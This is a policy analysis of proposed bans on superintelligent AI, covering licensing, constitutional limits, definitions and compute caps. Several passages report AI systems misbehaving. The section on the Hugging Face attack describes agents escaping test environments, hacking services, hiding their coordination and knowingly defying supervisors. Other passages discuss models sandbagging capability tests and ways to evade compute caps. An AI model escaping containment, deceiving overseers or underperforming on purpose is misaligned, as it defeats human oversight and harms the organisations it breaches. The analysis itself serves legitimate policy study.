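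A spending threshold would be a poor basis for a ban, because a developer with a budget of $400 million could find a cheap route to superintelligence without being covered by the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They think strict limits on possessing and using powerful models might then be needed, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident that governments should spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

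Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to supervise large developers as companies doesn't rule out a ban. A legislature could adopt it and also forbid everyone to build superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill already combines rules based on the company with rules based on the model to some extent, since its charter covers the whole company but a model's training compute determines who needs one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. They mainly argue about which facts should bring a developer under the law, and much less about whether the law may prohibit anything.

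### A slower pace under supervision

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. His three-step plan would have independent evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

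On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO proposed turning much of this into law. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the new proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

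Suppose a model takes 120 days to develop its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The generations then take 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on, so in theory any number of them could fit into 240 days. If the rule requires a 60-day wait before each model starts work, a year has room for at most six generations, however fast the models become. But each generation could still be a very large improvement on the last.

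Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which in the same example would allow up to 26 generations a year. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Anthropic itself chose the length of the wait, and a company that has just sold shares to the public has strong reasons to keep such delays short.

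Under Amodei's plan, every system would stay in the licensable tier. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Thezvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

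Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits are great. thezvi asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every relevant country and company joined. If so, he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether such a treaty is achievable. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone should build the technology soon, which better verification would not settle.

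Common Dreams reports that Casar's answer to Amodei was "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better". This was a little unfair, since the post proposed a law. The two men may not disagree much on recursive self-improvement, the subject of Casar's "skinny bill". Amodei wrote in September that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and his speed limits are meant to prevent AI from taking over the process completely.

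### Who gains power from a ban

A ban might also concentrate power in the people who run it or the people who escape it. Narayanan and Kapoor make part of this argument about licensing. They think it would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of products would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant could be rejected by every employer because they all used the same hiring tool. Those few companies would also have great influence over what people may say, which opinions they hear, and the officials who regulate the companies.

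These problems come from having few licensed suppliers. A law that banned only superintelligence would not change the number of companies selling ordinary AI. The American bill goes further, with an open-ended pause that would protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new rivals because they already have large models on the market.

Licences could be both unenforceable and strict enough to create monopolies if honest small firms obey while determined lawbreakers carry on. A ban could fail in the same way. If every company gave up superintelligence but one secret military programme continued, that programme would have no competition. Any ban carries this risk, and governments can reduce it only by getting better at finding secret projects.

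Some drafts also allow an exception to the ban. Miotti's 2023 plan reserved the most advanced research for a single international laboratory, and ControlAI's GUARD project would do some of the same work. Whoever directed such a laboratory would be closer to superintelligence than anyone else. Drafters could avoid this by allowing no exceptions, but a ban would still need inspections, which would reach more people as training gets cheaper.

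Advocates reply that AI is already concentrating power. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Amodei has raised a similar concern about his own industry, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" because they control large data centres, know best how to use the models and may be able to influence hundreds of millions of users.

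Anyone who could control a superintelligence would have far more power than an inspector gets from checking chips, so the inspectors look like the smaller danger, provided that courts and elected politicians can hold them to account. On this point, ControlAI's bipartisan commission seems safer than the American bill's cabinet department.

### The First Amendment

The constitutional objection applies only in the United States. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this could affect laws on AI. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher works at MIRI, so the difficulties they find deserve to be taken seriously.

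A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, and courts presume it unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1971 the government failed this test when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

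A licensing scheme for speech is an administrative prior restraint, which courts treat less harshly. It can be lawful if its standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify each refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content, does not need these safeguards.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They don't expect courts to protect weights, the numbers inside a trained model, which only instruct a machine. In a case about an academic's encryption program, an appeals court drew a similar line between code that people read and code that only computers use.

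MIRI's draft treaty is the most vulnerable to this doctrine because it would forbid some research by people. Mark and Scher think that making AI research secret by law would be a classic prior restraint, and they find no clear precedent for justifying one by a speculative risk, even of extinction. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to the bomb's known effects. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence about AI than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but a court might still find the danger too remote. Ratifying the treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution. MIRI could drop the research ban, but that would weaken the compute limit.

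The Sanders-Casar bill is legally safer because it bans systems rather than ideas. But Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment does protect AI, an outright ban or moratorium on development comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint, while a licence might survive. The bill's charters would then be easier to defend than its ban. The pause could be even harder to defend, because the regulator could keep developers waiting indefinitely instead of deciding promptly.

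The government would have a stronger case on some of the forbidden traits than on others. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, such as lessons in resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think courts would readily extend this reasoning to AI that helps people make biological weapons. They are less sure about loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

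The licensing proposals from ControlAI and Aguirre face a different problem, because they would make developers prove that a system is safe. If courts treated the licences as administrative restraints on speech, the government would instead have to prove that the system was dangerous. Courts might never treat them that way, since they have often upheld rules on software because of what the software does, including limits on code for making untraceable "ghost guns".

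Aguirre's compute cap is the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. It limits the number of operations regardless of what the model is for, and Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. American legislators could therefore ban the largest training runs with much less legal risk than they could ban research into making those runs smaller.

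## Can a law define superintelligence before it exists?

People should be able to find out whether an act is a crime before they commit it. A ban on superintelligence makes this hard, because a developer has to decide whether to train a model months before anyone can test what it does. If the finished model turns out to be a banned one, the developer has already broken the law. Better drafting can make it clearer which abilities are illegal, but developers would still have to predict which abilities their next model will have.

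### Testing before and after training

Developers forecast a large model's average error before they train it. They train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as compute grows, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. These forecasts are often quite accurate, but they don't show whether the model will be able to break into a computer or run an experiment. Later training and added tools can also give the model skills that the curve doesn't cover.

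A regulator could require tests during training, since developers routinely save copies of an unfinished model. Suppose a company tests a copy every ten days. If the model gains a forbidden ability on day 63, the company finds out on day 70, after possessing an illegal system for a week. More frequent tests would shorten the delay but slow training.

The Sanders-Casar bill covers possession as well as development, and its criminal penalties apply to people who are reckless. If Larkfield's managers had tested carefully, they would probably not be reckless during that week. But from day 70 they would know about the ability, and keeping the model long enough to study it could be a crime. A legislature could give developers a short period to report a forbidden ability and shut the model down without punishment. It could also require them to stop at a lower level of ability, so that a model that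 exceeded expectations would be less likely to be a superintelligence.

Prosecutors may not always need a capability test. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. In American law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If a company told investors that it was building a superintelligence and bought the chips to do it, its emails and budgets could be enough to convict it, even if its model had not yet done anything remarkable. The attempt provision wouldn't cover a company that accidentally built a superintelligence while trying to make a better coding assistant, which is the kind of accident ControlAI fears.

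### "Most domains"

The bill would ban AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks. To apply this, somebody has to list the domains, and the choice of list can determine whether a model is legal. For example, if an official lists ten fields and a model beats people in four of them, including mathematics, the model is legal. But if the official splits mathematics into five branches and the model beats people in all five, it wins in 8 of 14 fields and is illegal.

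The official also has to decide which people to compare the model with. It might outperform almost anyone on tax law but not a good tax lawyer. The Future of Life Institute's petition is clearer. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS that a system smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". But a model could surpass the best experts in most fields and still not meet either standard.

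The new department would presumably choose the fields and the people, with help from its board of experts. Developers would probably run most of the tests, since they have the models and the staff, but a developer close to the legal threshold would have a strong reason to run them poorly. Officials or outside evaluators could repeat some of the tests.

A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer may have trained it to do this, or it may be an unintended result of training. A model near the line wouldn't have to hide much. If it beats people in 52 of 100 fields, failing the tests in two would leave it ahead in only half, not most. Examiners may be able to recover a hidden skill by retraining a copy of the model on a few worked examples, but doing this across 100 fields would take a lot of work.

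### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

This phrase, from the sponsors' first summary, would cover a model that is one small change away from being a superintelligence. Keep the Future Human uses similar wording in its definition of autonomy. Neither text specifies how easy the change must be, or for whom.

A regulator could answer both questions by setting a budget. For example, five engineers might get a month and $1 million to make the model as capable as they can, using any published method. If the result crossed the line, the original model would be illegal. The engineers should work with the model's weights, because anyone who steals or downloads them can retrain the model, while a customer who only sends it questions can do much less.

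The same model might pass in March and fail in July because researchers had published a better retraining method in between. The owner would have done nothing new, so the law would have to give the owner notice and time to withdraw the model. If the public had already downloaded it, the owner couldn't withdraw it.

Still, the phrase makes abilities harder to hide. Engineers trying to improve a model may well uncover a hidden skill, and the law would treat that skill like a new one. The sponsors gave up some of this protection when they left the phrase out of their later definition.

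### "Sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity

Nobody can directly test whether a model could overthrow a government. Examiners could have it attack a replica of a power company's network, persuade volunteers to act against their own interests, or run a project for weeks without help. Overthrowing a government would take all these skills together, against people who fight back, so a model might pass every test and still be incapable of it. A model could also deliberately underperform on a single test, and examiners would wrongly conclude that it lacked a necessary skill.

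Whether a model is capable enough to be banned also depends on how vulnerable other systems are. A model might be able to shut down a country's electricity only because the grid operators run old software. Once the operators replace it, the same model may be legal again. Probably only security agencies know enough about such weaknesses to judge this, and they would be reluctant to explain their judgement in open court.

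The British bill has a more practical definition. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in Parliament after ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It covers AI that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Officials could run exercises to see whether a model can defeat a particular authority, such as the police unit that investigates cyberattacks. "Circumvent" is easy to satisfy, since a model that helps a smuggler avoid customs has circumvented an authority. The bill's scope would therefore depend mostly on the requirement of serious damage to national security.

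ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another British proposal, which would count an AI as a superintelligence only if it could threaten national security on its own, escape human oversight and destabilise relations between countries. A system that could only escape oversight would not count.

### "Capable of breaking out"

*A Narrow Path*'s rule against AI that can escape is easier to test. Examiners could put a model in an enclosure, tell it to escape, and count how often it succeeds. The regulator would have to specify the enclosure, because otherwise a developer could test the model in a strong one and use a weaker one for daily work.

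Even a long series of failures wouldn't prove that the model can't escape. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, examiners who watch 300 attempts have a 74% chance of seeing no escape. If the developer then runs 1,000 copies and each tries once, there is a 63% chance that at least one escapes. Copies that share what they learn would probably do better. To make "capable" precise, a regulator would need to set a maximum escape rate and a number of attempts.

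Testing is also risky. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Outside evaluators are less likely than a developer to overlook a forbidden ability, but they need test environments at least as secure as the developer's.

A model might also hide its ability to escape. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their cheating and coordination, according to Axios, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. This is evidence that AI systems can hide what they are doing, and weaker evidence that they would fail a test on purpose, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that they couldn't.

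### Vagueness and prison sentences

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear, under a doctrine called void for vagueness. It comes from the constitutional rule against taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Vague laws also let police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to punish.

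In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones because mistakes have more severe consequences. It tolerates more in rules for businesses, which can ask a regulator what a rule means, and in laws that punish only people who knew they were doing wrong. A loose definition might therefore be precise enough for the Sanders-Casar bill's charters but too vague for its 20-year prison sentences. Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, which protects defendants somewhat, but less than requiring proof of knowledge would.

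The bill's description of a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence would be hard to defend on its own. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down longer sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One reason was that judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. Judges would also have to imagine what an AI's trait might one day lead to. The six listed traits are more concrete, though some of their wording is also vague. Reason points out that people could debate whether a doubling in the speed of progress means that AI has "greatly" accelerated research.

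A rule can be clear even when it is hard to know whether someone has broken it. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact prosecutors must prove, not if that fact is merely hard to prove. A ban on models that escape a specified enclosure more than once in 1,000 attempts would probably be clear enough, although no developer could know before training that its model would comply. The vagueness doctrine therefore wouldn't protect a developer who made a bad forecast, but the need to prove recklessness might.

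British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. A judge could declare that an offence is too unclear to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, but the law would stay in force unless Parliament changed it.

The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September put into effect Trump's plan to call all AI "super intelligence". The order changes no statute, but it gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. If Congress adopted a broad definition and then banned superintelligence without defining it separately, the ban could seem to cover ordinary AI too.

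### Banning drugs that nobody has invented

Supporters of a ban can reply that legislatures already forbid things they can't fully describe. In the 1980s, for example, chemists were avoiding American drug law by slightly changing the molecules of banned drugs, so that the new substances weren't on any list. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a new substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a banned drug's, and its actual or intended effect is similar or stronger. Dealers can get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill.

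"Substantially similar" has no precise meaning in chemistry. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one drug, but most courts have upheld it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a dealer knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it illegal, and noted that such requirements reduce concerns about vagueness. The Drug Enforcement Administration can also list new drugs by name, so fewer cases depend on the loose wording.

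A Department of Artificial Intelligence could work in much the same way. It could publish its list of domains, its tests and the human scores that a model must not exceed. It could also give developers written opinions on their plans and add specific kinds of systems to the prohibited list as examiners learned more. Rules like these would greatly weaken the objection that nobody can tell what the law means.

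The comparison doesn't help with prediction, though. A chemist can draw a molecule and compare it with the banned ones before making it, whereas the developer of a large model has nothing similar to examine. Drug regulators can also learn from their mistakes, banning a new drug after it reaches the street and hurts people. If advocates are right about superintelligence, nobody could correct the law after the first one. This is a good reason to draw the line well below superintelligence, where regulators could survive an error and adjust the rules, but a line that low may cover systems people already use.

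### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declines to say that Astra is AGI. Whether Astra would be illegal would depend heavily on which definition a legislature chose.

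| Definition | Would it cover Astra? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks (the sponsors' first summary) | Probably |
| Exceeds people across most domains or tasks (the bill as introduced) | Unclear; it depends on the list of domains and the people chosen for comparison |
| Has any of six precursor traits (the bill as introduced) | Yes, if the sponsors are right about current models |
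| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (the Future of Life Institute's petition) | Almost certainly not |

Under the sponsors' first definition, a prosecutor would only have to show that Astra matches people on a broad range of tasks, and could choose tasks that suit it. OpenAI would also have to explain away its own president's remark. Companies might respond by saying less about their models' capabilities, which would make the regulator's work harder. OpenAI would have a much better defence if the comparison were with the best experts in each field. The "match or exceed" wording therefore sets the ban's threshold somewhere around the level of the best models of late 2026, and whether those models are banned depends on which humans they are compared with.

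The sponsors raised the threshold for superintelligence by changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds", but they kept a lower threshold in the list of traits. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate, they say that AI models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Reason magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. That seems a fair reading of the text, although a court would need evidence about each model beyond a press release.

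According to Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, includes both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence. The autonomy requirement would help exclude a model that answers questions brilliantly but needs a person to direct it. Examiners would have to measure how long Astra can work unattended as well as how well it scores.

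### The agents that reached Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack.

A rule against escaping and a rule against being able to escape both cover these agents. The second would have applied earlier, because the agents had the ability before they used it. But the second rule could have prevented the attack only if somebody had tested for escape beforehand under similar conditions. An examiner who tested one agent alone might have seen it stay inside, and OpenAI could then have argued that the model was legal because only the group could break out. To close this gap, a law should define a system to include all the copies that work together and the software that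 connects them.

Meta's incident the same summer is harder to classify. A misconfigured test gave one of its models internet access, and the model then hacked another company. The model arguably didn't escape, since it had already been given access, so a ban on escape alone might miss this case. ControlAI's limits on access to outside systems could cover it, and so could the American bill's rule on hacking.

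The July agents don't look like a superintelligence under the other definitions. They compromised one company and reached four other services, which falls far short of disempowering humanity and is little evidence of how they would perform in most domains. The British definition probably wouldn't cover them either, because an attack on a private company doesn't show that a system can defeat national authorities.

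A ban on systems able to break out would therefore cover systems that companies already had in the summer of 2026. *Reason* treats the American bill's similar reach as a flaw. A supporter of *A Narrow Path* could answer that what happened in July is the best argument for drawing the line there, because the agents did what the rule forbids. That answer is persuasive for agents that a company can't contain, but less so for a model that stays under control and uses the same skills to help companies find holes in their own security.

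Any legislature that chose this line would also have to deal with existing models. The US Constitution doesn't allow Congress to punish a company for building a model before the law took effect, but Congress could punish it for keeping the model afterwards. Companies would need time to remove the ability or delete the model. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* is more flexible and would allow restrictions on precursors, "including prohibition where appropriate". Officials could decide whether to ban systems like the July agents, but developers wouldn't know where the prohibited tier began until they did.

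## Does a compute cap catch what it is meant to ban?

A compute cap avoids most of the trouble with definitions, because nobody has to decide whether a model is superintelligent. The developer adds up the operations and compares the total with the legal limit. Whether that limit will prevent dangerous systems is less certain, and the answer changes from year to year as algorithms improve.

### Why drafters count operations

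Developers can estimate a training run's total compute in advance because training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield's managers would know both counts when they rented the chips, so they would know whether the plan was legal.

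During training, an inspector can check the developer's compute figure by counting chips and hours. If H100s average 40% of their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 320,000 of them for three months. A company with a tenth as many chips couldn't finish it in that time. A foreign government that isn't allowed inside can still look for the buildings and their power supply.

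A compute cap needs sound rules for counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and they also want rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. Aguirre's method may discourage them, because it adds all fine-tuning to a model's total. A developer whose model was just under the cap couldn't legally train it further to refuse dangerous requests.

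### Where the lines fall

The proposals set thresholds at three levels. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, ControlAI and the American bill would require approval at about 10²⁵ and above, and Aguirre would ban anything above 10²⁷. The table compares these thresholds with estimates for well-known models. The first two figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and the others from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI.

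| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Lines it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. None of the published estimates reached Aguirre's cap.

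Many of these estimates are rough. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing it above the 10²⁵ line. Outsiders can therefore spot a run far above a limit much more reliably than one slightly above it. A regulator would need the developer's own records to decide close cases.

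Grok 4 is still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. There is no well-documented public estimate of the training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed at the time, but some models may now exceed it.

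A cap at that level has also become easier to exceed. Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In theory, those chips could handle six runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, each lasting three months.

### How better algorithms wear down a cap

Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, writes that developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. A cap blocks only the first. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁷ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

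| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 440 |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2029 could match today's 10²⁷-FLOP model with about as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. If they become six times as efficient each year, the developer would need slightly less compute than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. Aguirre's cap would allow both runs, and the second wouldn't need a training licence from the regulator ControlAI proposes.

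The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the measured rate at two to six times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses three times a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Aguirre uses 2.5, from work on image recognition, and admits in a note that if the most capable systems improved that quickly, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Several estimates for language models are higher than his.

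Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, which is one reason estimates of it differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale of ability and separates the contribution of compute from everything else. In simplified form, ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. The central estimates are 0.168 for *k* and a rise of 0.297 a year in *b*, so the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. This factor depends heavily on *k*. It would be 2.7 if *k* were 0.3, and more than 19 if *k* were 0.1. Across several sets of models, the study's estimates of the factor range from 1 to 50. *b* also includes anything else that improves scores without adding compute, such as better training data.

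The estimate also depends on which models researchers compare. When the same study looked only at models with the most efficient algorithms for their time, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. A regulator should probably pay more attention to the higher figure, because the developer most likely to build something dangerous under the cap is the one with the best methods.

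Some of the measured progress may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with experiments on very small models. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together produced only about an eightfold gain. Most of the gain at larger scales came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Much of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

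If the gains grow with scale, developers got part of their past progress by training larger models, and a cap that held training at a fixed size might lose force more slowly than the historical rates imply. But if most progress comes from a few discoveries, an annual average is a poor guide for a regulator, because a cap might hold for three years and then lose most of its force when someone publishes one paper.

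Leahy and Alfour make a similar case against relying on data centre bans. They cite an estimate that the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from about $43,000 to $73. They call this an improvement in training efficiency, but the figures are in dollars and so include cheaper chips. Over about seven years, that is a 2.5-fold fall each year. If chip prices account for a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate in *Mechanisms to Verify*, better methods account for a factor of about 1.9. This is at the low end of the estimates, and GPT-2 is small by today's standards, so it fits the idea that larger models gain more from better methods.

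Aguirre's international agency could lower the cap as training methods improve, but it would have to choose a rate, and companies keep their best methods secret. If each year the agency cut the cap to a third and training became six times as efficient, after three years developers could train a model within the cap that would take eight times the original cap with today's methods.

### Longer thinking, copied skills and scattered chips

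Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning models, which work through problems step by step in writing before they answer. On some tests, this improves results as much as using ten times more compute in training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has warned that developers could shift their spending from training models to running them, which would leave training caps with little to restrict.

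*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this with public results on several benchmarks. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute tenfold usually requires about 25 times more inference, although these two token counts differ only by a factor of 14. By either figure, more computation at inference can partly replace training.

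Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point, however. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number. On a hard scientific programming test, the larger of two OpenAI models, trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller, gained about five times as much from each extra token. A 10²⁴-FLOP model is therefore unlikely to match a 10²⁷-FLOP one just by using more tokens per answer. The data are limited and don't cover the common method of generating many answers and keeping the best, so a cap should still leave some margin for gains from inference.

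Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on inference does little about this. Keep the Future Human estimates that the original GPT-4 used 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per token. At that rate, writing 1.6 million tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, which a system running at the limit would finish in nine seconds. His cap on total compute would count those operations, but they would use only about a millionth of it. The speed limit is more useful against thousands of copies working together at high speed.

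Ord also worries that developers could use one model to train the next. The first model reasons at length about hard problems, and the developer trains its successor to give the same answers quickly. The successor then reasons at length about harder problems, and so on. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't tell from public data whether companies do this, but found that it is becoming much cheaper. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates vary widely.

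Aguirre's accounting handles distillation well because it counts the compute used to train the teacher model and generate its answers toward the student model's total. At GPT-4's rate, generating a trillion tokens takes 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half the cap. Counting only the student's own training would miss all of this compute. MIRI's treaty addresses the same problem with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that makes a base model more capable.

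Both approaches depend on knowing where the training data came from. Leahy and Alfour say that Chinese developers have used public access to American systems to train their own models on the output. A developer who does this secretly can accurately report the compute used to train its own model and leave out the compute used to train the model that produced the data. Even an honest developer may not know that second figure, since the leading companies don't publish it. Aguirre's plan to attach compute totals to outputs would help the honest developer, but someone trying to evade the cap could copy the text and remove the label.

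Aguirre's accounting also leaves out trial models that engineers choose to discard, which makes a cap less effective. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best way to train. A company could use several times 10²⁷ FLOP in total on such experiments, each below the cap, and apply what it learned to train a much better legal model.

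Developers can also split one training run between several sites. The total compute stays the same, so a run above the cap would still be illegal, but it would be harder to find. Aguirre would require remote permission only for tightly connected clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A hundred clusters of 900 H100s each would all fall below that threshold, but together they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 129 days at full speed.

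A training run split across sites would be slower without fast connections between them. Keep the Future Human proposes building lists of permitted connections into the hardware, which could make such a run harder still, though developers might get around the lists by passing updates between sites through ordinary computers. Epoch AI suggests that legitimate developers may also spread training over more clusters if they can't keep lengthening their runs, and the techniques they develop would help anyone trying to hide a run.

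### Harmless models above the line

A compute cap can also ban models that pose little danger. Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. These may raise concerns about fake videos, but they are not an obvious route to superintelligence. MIRI's limit would stop companies from training new video generators at that scale, and the American bill would make them obtain a charter first.

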